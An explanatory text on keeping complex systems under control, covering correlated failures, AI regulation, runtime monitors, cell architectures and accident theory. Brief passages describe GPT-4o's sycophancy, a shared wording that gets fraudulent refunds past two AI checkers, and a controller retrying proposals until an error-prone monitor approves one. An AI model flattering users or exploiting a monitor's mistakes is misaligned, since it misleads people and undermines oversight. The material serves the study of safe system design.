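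When a system has no common owner, people may lose the ability to find out what went wrong as well as to prevent it. A company investigating its own outage can read its code and run the failure again, but investigators of the 2010 flash crash had neither the trading programs nor any way to repeat the day. The CFTC assembled the E-mini data within weeks because one exchange held all of it. The SEC needed a dedicated team for about three months to combine the records for shares, which every exchange kept in its own format.

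### When many firms share a supplier

Firms that neither trade nor compete with each other can also fail together if they all rely on the same supplier. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, at least one will fail on 63 percent of days, but ten or more will fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years. If they fail only when a common supplier does, all 100 will fail on one day in 100, on average, and none will fail on the other days. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, but the variance of the daily number is 100 times as great in the second.

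Failures do much more harm when they coincide. If one shop's website is down, customers can buy from another, and repair engineers are easy to find. Neither is true if all the shops' websites are down at once.

Choosing the shared supplier may still be the right decision for every firm. If the supplier fails on only 0.1 percent of days, each firm cuts its own risk by 90 percent. But all 100 firms will now fail together about once every three years, which would almost never have happened before. A firm that considers only its own reliability has no reason to notice this, and may not even know that it shares a supplier. The shop could pay a second courier in case the first fails, without learning that both rent their computers from the same cloud company.

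Cloud services are highly concentrated. In 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received between 30 and 40 percent of what UK customers spent on cloud infrastructure. Market share is only a rough guide to the risk, because both companies divide their services into regions that are meant to fail separately. That separation was incomplete in Amazon's 2025 outage and in the Microsoft 365 outage a year later. A supplier can also bring down systems it doesn't host, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

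AI models may spread faults in a similar way, because many companies build products on the same few foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt). Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a small defect in such a model can reach every product built on it, and that an attack that works on one model may also work on others with a similar design.

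Buying models from different companies may do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Knight and Leveson had found the same weakness in programs that different people wrote from the same specification.

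Suppose the shop uses one model to approve refunds and another to check the first, and each approves 5 percent of fraudulent claims. If their mistakes are independent, one fraudulent claim in 400 gets past both. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, one in 40 does. A customer who finds a wording that works can use it many times, in many shops.

Concentration also has an advantage. A supplier that finds a fault can correct it for all its customers, whereas 100 firms with separate systems would each have to make the repair, and some never would. This advantage has to be weighed against the risk that all the customers' systems fail at once.

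### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, with controlling any new technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The shop had a small version of this problem with free delivery. In the first week, it could easily have dropped the £50 threshold, but it did not know that customers would order socks only to send them back. A year later it knew this, but customers had come to expect free delivery and rivals had copied the offer.

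Kolt and colleagues make much the same argument about AI. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least, and may achieve little by the time officials have good evidence.

The history of leaded petrol suggests two objections to the dilemma. First, early control can fail for reasons other than ignorance. Public-health scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began selling it, and several workers had already died making the additive. Governments had a reason to act but let sales continue. Second, people can remove an entrenched technology. Many cars had used leaded petrol, yet one country after another banned it, and in 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling it for road vehicles.

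Neither objection refutes Collingridge, who claimed only that late control was difficult, and a delay of almost a century is a good example of that difficulty. But the objections do show that the dilemma is a tendency rather than a law, and it is less of an excuse for waiting because some harms are foreseeable. Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies that would be cheap to correct if they turned out badly.

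### OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI found it harder than expected to withdraw GPT-4o, which had been the default model for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Software should be among the easier technologies to withdraw, since its maker may only have to switch it off.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company decided within 24 hours to make the old model available to them again, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

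GPT-4o was also the model that OpenAI accidentally made sycophantic in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes it as known for pleasing people and notes that some users had become attached to it. Warmth and sycophancy are different, but similar enough that correcting one can reduce the other. A developer may therefore face the most resistance from users over the behaviour it most wants to change.

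OpenAI announced a second retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then it had adjusted later models in response to the complaints and let users choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. It reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage may also understate how much GPT-4o mattered to those who could use it, if the total includes free users, who could no longer choose it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to recreate the model before it disappeared. OpenAI continued to offer it to developers for their own programs.

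The users delayed OpenAI by about six months and influenced the replacement, but did not stop it. This is fairly weak evidence that society is losing control of AI, because OpenAI was replacing a product with what it considered a better one and could wait. If it had discovered that GPT-4o was dangerous, it could have switched the model off despite the complaints. Withdrawal would be much harder if hospitals or banks had built essential services on the model. A developer that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot withdraw the copies.

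### Proposals based on complexity

Several researchers have used complex systems theory to suggest how governments should regulate AI. Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, with automated checks where there are too many systems for people to inspect. They also recommend that regulators revise their rules as they learn more and, if harm could spread quickly, act on less evidence than usual. For example, regulators could demand extra safeguards after the first worrying results from a test instead of waiting for the complete study.

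The third recommendation depends on how harm grows. Suppose 1,000 firms use a trading program with a suspected flaw. If the number of firms doubles every week, a regulator who waits five weeks for better evidence will face 32,000 firms. If the number is steady, the delay adds only five more weeks of harm at the present level, and the evidence may be worth the wait. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to look closely at how connected a system is to others. They don't say what level of risk should trigger action, which is the hardest part of the decision. Acting early also has drawbacks, since many suspected flaws will turn out to be harmless.

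Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises laws that sort AI systems into risk categories, as the European Union's AI Act does, because companies adapt to the categories. If a law required audits of any pricing model that served more than a million customers, a company with 1.2 million could split its customers between two models. It would then comply with the law without making customers any safer. Paz wants regulators to map how companies, users and incentives affect one another, simulate a rule's effects before adopting it, and keep revising it afterwards.

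Paz describes well how regulation can fail, but offers little evidence of how often it does, or that the alternative works better. Simulation is also difficult because companies keep their programs secret, which is why the Flash Crash was hard to explain. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation that could produce a similar crash, but acknowledged that other explanations were possible.

Rules that are easy to revise are also easier to abolish, a further drawback visible in Kolt and colleagues' own examples. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left much to the discretion of government agencies, and a later president could change it without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is harder to amend, though parts of it allow for updates.

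### The record of institutions

A more optimistic view is that societies have often brought widespread technologies under workable control without being able to predict them. In the United States, road deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966, when Congress passed a law on vehicle safety standards, to under 1.3 in 2023. Better roads and medical care contributed, and the fall had begun before the law, but few people would call cars uncontrollable. Governments also agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, although refrigerators and spray cans worldwide depended on them.

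The aftermath of the Flash Crash is a closer comparison. Within months, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers, which paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10 percent or more in five minutes. Berman reported in October 2010 that they had operated in about a dozen shares and that the trial had been successful. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* records that the SEC banned stub quotes that November. Regulators made trades at one cent much less likely without settling who had caused the crash. They could do this without owning the trading programs because they had authority over the exchanges that all the programs used.

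Such rules can have side effects of their own. On 24 August 2015, a successor to the circuit breakers halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC staff's count. Many of the halts affected funds whose value depends on other shares, and traders could not easily price a fund while some of those shares were not trading. Exchanges and regulators then revised the rules again, much as Paz recommends.

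These examples are favourable, since people who argue that control works naturally choose cases in which it did. They also have features that AI may lack. A car model stays on sale for years and its maker is easy to identify, while AI companies release new models every few months. The SEC could make rules for every US stock exchange, but no single regulator has authority over all AI developers, which work in several countries and can have customers in almost any of them. The ozone agreement crossed borders, but relatively few companies made the chemicals, and they were able to develop substitutes.

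## Which methods keep a system within bounds without predicting everything it does?

Stock exchange circuit breakers work regardless of what the trading programs are doing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) includes them among everyday examples of having a backup plan. Engineers can protect a single machine or program in the same way, by setting a limit it must not cross and adding a mechanism that acts before it crosses that limit.

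### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, associated with the computer scientist Lui Sha, pairs a complex controller that performs well but hasn't been fully verified with a simpler, less capable one that has. A monitor switches control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to put the system in an unsafe state.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. The surrounding software lets it rearrange a list but not add, remove or alter any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The final answer is always correct, even if the fast program has many bugs.

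A moving machine's actions have to be checked before their results are known. Suppose a trained model drives a cart towards a wall in the online shop's warehouse, and the simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. A cart moving at v metres per second needs v²/4 metres to stop. To stop in time from d metres away, it can therefore be moving at no more than 2√d metres per second, which is 6 metres per second at 9 metres. A cart doing 8 metres per second at that distance needs 16 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

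The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose it checks every half second, the cart is 9 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second, and the model outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the cart braked now, it could stop within 6.25 metres. After half a second of acceleration, it would be moving at 6 metres per second and would need 9 metres to stop, but only 6.25 would be left. The monitor therefore rejects the command and brakes.

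The monitor works regardless of why the model commands acceleration, so the shop can retrain the model every night without verifying the monitor again. Despite the law of requisite variety, the monitor also does not need a different response to each kind of bad command, since any stop short of the wall is good enough.

The method has three main conditions. First, the system must be able to reach a known safe state. The cart can stop and an aeroplane may be able to circle somewhere safe, but switching off a hospital's records system would not make patients safe. Second, the monitor must be reliable and use the right figures. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the speed limit at 9 metres falls from 6 to about 4.2 metres per second, and a monitor using the old figure will let the cart crash. Third, the simple controller must take over in time. Sha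 adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple one. CrowdStrike's sensor had no such separation from Windows, so its error stopped the whole computer.

### Runtime assurance in fighter aircraft

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. The US Air Force uses it on F-16 fighters, where the complex controller is the pilot. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a steep turn and the aircraft went into a dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

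The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft between 2014 and July 2020. Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of about 0.2 percent on its failure rate in similar conditions.

The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted.

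Runtime assurance adds cost and more parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job. They also ask how to check the checker itself, which is usually kept simple enough to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup controller's plans while the system runs, so engineers need not verify that controller in advance. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed.

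### When the monitor makes mistakes

Simplex suits a language model less well than a cart. Refusing to answer is a simple fallback, but nobody can define a harmful answer with a formula like 2√d, so the monitor is often another trained model, which also makes mistakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that thresholds set by testing are not guarantees, and that some properties depend on information a monitor lacks at runtime.

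A monitor's mistakes matter more when the complex controller can try again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe actions. If its mistakes are independent, a controller that proposes ten unsafe actions has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one approved, and one that proposes 50 has a 92 percent chance. This can happen even when the controller is not adversarial, because many ordinary planning programs retry after a rejection.

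To fix this, Wan and colleagues work out the whole set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal. In the warehouse, the monitor would measure the cart's position and speed, calculate the greatest safe acceleration, and accept any proposal below it. The measurement may still be wrong, but additional proposals do not create more chances of a mistake.

No monitor can make up for information it lacks. Suppose the cart's sensors give the same readings on wet and dry floors. At 9 metres from the wall, 5 metres per second is safe on a dry floor but not on a wet one. A monitor that permits this speed 90 percent of the time on dry floors will permit it just as often on wet ones. Wan and colleagues prove a general version, α + β + δ ≥ 1, where α is the risk of permitting something unsafe, β is the allowed chance of failing to permit something useful, and δ measures how far the available information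 distinguishes the two situations. In the example, δ is 0 and β is 0.1, so α is at least 0.9. A stricter monitor would slow the cart on dry floors too, but adding a moisture sensor could improve both safety and usefulness.

### Dividing a service into cells

Engineers can also limit the harm from failures that no monitor detects in time. One way is to run several copies of the service, called cells, each with its own servers, data and fixed group of customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments.

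If the shop divides a million customers equally among ten cells, a failure confined to one cell affects 100,000 of them. With 100 cells, it affects 10,000. Cells do not by themselves reduce average downtime. If each cell is down 0.1 percent of the time, the average customer loses about nine hours of service a year, however many cells there are. Partial outages become more common as cells are added, as with the partitions described earlier. With 100 cells that fail independently, at least one is down almost 10 percent of the time.

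Cells also make a staged rollout more informative. In the earlier example, a new version that opened eight database connections per server brought down the whole shop, but only when it reached the 34th of 100 servers. Suppose the shop had ten cells, each with ten servers and a database that accepts 60 connections. The first fully updated cell would need 80 connections and fail, so the shop would discover the fault while losing a tenth of its customers' orders. AWS (2025) recommends setting a maximum cell size, which also lets engineers test a cell at the largest load it will ever have.

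Small cells need more spare capacity in proportion to their load. If the shop receives an average of 10,000 independent requests a second, the standard deviation is 100, and 3 percent spare capacity covers a rise of three standard deviations. A cell that receives an average of 100 requests a second has a standard deviation of 10 and needs 30 percent for the same protection. Slides published by USENIX (2024) describe this as balancing the number of users affected against cost. Cells also lose much of their benefit if they are unequal in size, since a failure in a cell with 40 percent of the customers affects 40 percent of them.

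The calculation holds only for failures that stay inside one cell. A fault in the program that directs customers to their cells can affect everyone, and so can a bad configuration file sent to all the cells at once. Because the cells run the same software, they also share its faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear control systems, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is a fault present in every identical copy, and the usual defence is to use different designs.

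### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that separately written programs often fail together, but it also shows how much protection different designs still give. Students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

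The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the geometry.

Voting still reduced failures. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three programs picked at random from the 27 would fail on average about 37 times per million inputs. This is 19 times less often than a single program, but if the programs failed independently, the rate would be about one per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30. The exact figures apply only to these students and this small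 problem.

Writing three programs also divides the team's effort. On these figures, three versions are worth having only if each is less than 19 times as unreliable as the single program the team could have written. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's conclusion that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours parts that work in different ways, such as different kinds of sensor, over several versions of the same function. Fog is less likely to impair both a camera and a radar than to impair two programs that both read the camera.

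### Safety as constraints on interactions

Leveson later developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for hazards that does not assume any part has broken. It treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints on how parts interact. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid, and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them.
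2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Suppose the shop needs at least nine of its ten servers for its usual traffic, and a program sends health checks to the servers and removes any that do not reply. The loss to avoid is that customers cannot order, and the hazard is having fewer than nine servers in service. The third stage is to examine the command "remove a server" in four ways.

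| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The program does not give it | A faulty server keeps losing orders |
| The program gives it when it should not | A healthy server goes out of service |
| The timing or order is wrong | A server goes before its replacement is ready |
| It lasts too long or too short a time | A repaired server stays out during the evening peak |

The fourth stage is to work out why the program might remove healthy servers. For example, heavy traffic might delay all ten replies, so the program wrongly concludes that every server has failed and removes them all. Facebook's name servers disappeared from the internet in much the same way in 2021. The shop can prevent this, whatever delays the replies, by requiring a person's approval before the program removes a second server.

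In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, analysts usually consider how each part might fail. They would readily find the effects of a broken server, but could miss a case in which the program removes working servers. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Takuto Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the fault tree analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found that STPA identified additional causes. Leveson has an obvious interest in that result. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA and STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system and found that the two gave broadly similar results. Using STPA alongside the older methods therefore seems sensible.

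STPA need not be expensive. Mylius describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Such estimates are easier to make in hindsight, but the pilot cost little compared with a major outage.

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI company that does research with a language model it does not fully trust. The analysis found organisational faults as well as technical ones. For example, staff might detect a serious problem but delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure. It also found that a safeguard might fail without anyone knowing, because nothing confirmed that it had worked. Testing the model alone would find neither problem. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same factors, and the exercise did not measure whether a real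 company became safer. The analysis also depends on the diagram drawn in the second stage, so it can easily miss an unintended dependency that the diagram leaves out.

### Approving changes in advance

Safety arguments usually assume a fixed version of a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that updates to AI models undermine this assumption. One response is to limit in advance how a system may change. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 2* describes planned adaptation, in which engineers define every permitted configuration during development so that they can check them all. A system with three parts and four settings for each has only 64 configurations. With 20 such parts it has about a trillion, which is too many to check individually, so engineers need a more general argument or fewer settings.

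The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs fresh authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

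For example, a company's plan for a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to find at least 90 percent of the collapsed lungs in a separate set of images and raise no more false alarms than the old one. If the company wanted the program to detect pneumonia as well, it would have to apply again, because changes made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

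The tests in such a plan have the same problem with retries as Wan and colleagues' monitor. If a company trains ten versions that are all slightly too weak, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a final test on new images. Plans also work poorly for a product built on another company's language model, because the supplier may change the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

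The FDA authorised heart-ultrasound software with such a plan in 2020. By 2025 its list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,000 entries, but only a small minority had plans. Many were older than the law, so this is weak evidence that manufacturers dislike the scheme. To judge whether the scheme keeps patients safe, the FDA would need to compare how devices perform before and after their planned changes.

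### Are accidents inevitable?

All these methods depend on people to maintain monitors, keep cells separate and act on warnings. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try. These systems have complex interactions, which operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and tight coupling, which lets trouble spread before anyone can stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but an indicator light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, suggested that it had closed. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water.

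Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make a complex, tightly coupled system less safe by adding interactions. He also thought such systems place conflicting demands on the people running them, because complex interactions require people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions exactly.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage both. On aircraft carriers, they found a strict hierarchy for routine work, but at busy moments decisions moved to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing if the deck looked unsafe. This is good evidence that Perrow's conflict is not absolute. But the researchers chose these organisations because of their good records, so the studies cannot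 show how often the same habits fail elsewhere.

Engineers can also change the two properties Perrow's argument depends on, tight coupling and complexity. Cells loosen coupling, and Simplex keeps the most critical part of a system simple. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that engineers can't redesign.

Aviation is a useful test because Perrow considered flying both complex and tightly coupled. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while aircraft came to depend far more on software, which is strong evidence against the idea that such systems must stay dangerous. But at the later rate, four billion boardings a year would still lead to about 290 deaths, which is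 consistent with Perrow's narrower claim that accidents will never stop altogether. The practices that high-reliability researchers describe also can't explain the whole improvement, since better engines, simulators and ground-collision warnings helped. Airlines also make millions of similar flights a year, so their investigators have far more to learn from than the builders of a unique system do.

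Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, offer a different explanation of disasters, arguing that people often knew about the risks beforehand but did not act, for organisational and economic reasons. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, and pilots did not learn about important differences from an earlier version of the system. The software interacted badly with the sensor and the pilots, as Perrow would expect, but Boeing could have used a second sensor and told the pilots more.

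The collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near a Washington airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, supports Kroll and colleagues' view. For almost 16 years before it, no US passenger airline crash had killed more than one passenger. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. The data had shown the danger long before the accident, but nobody acted on it in time.
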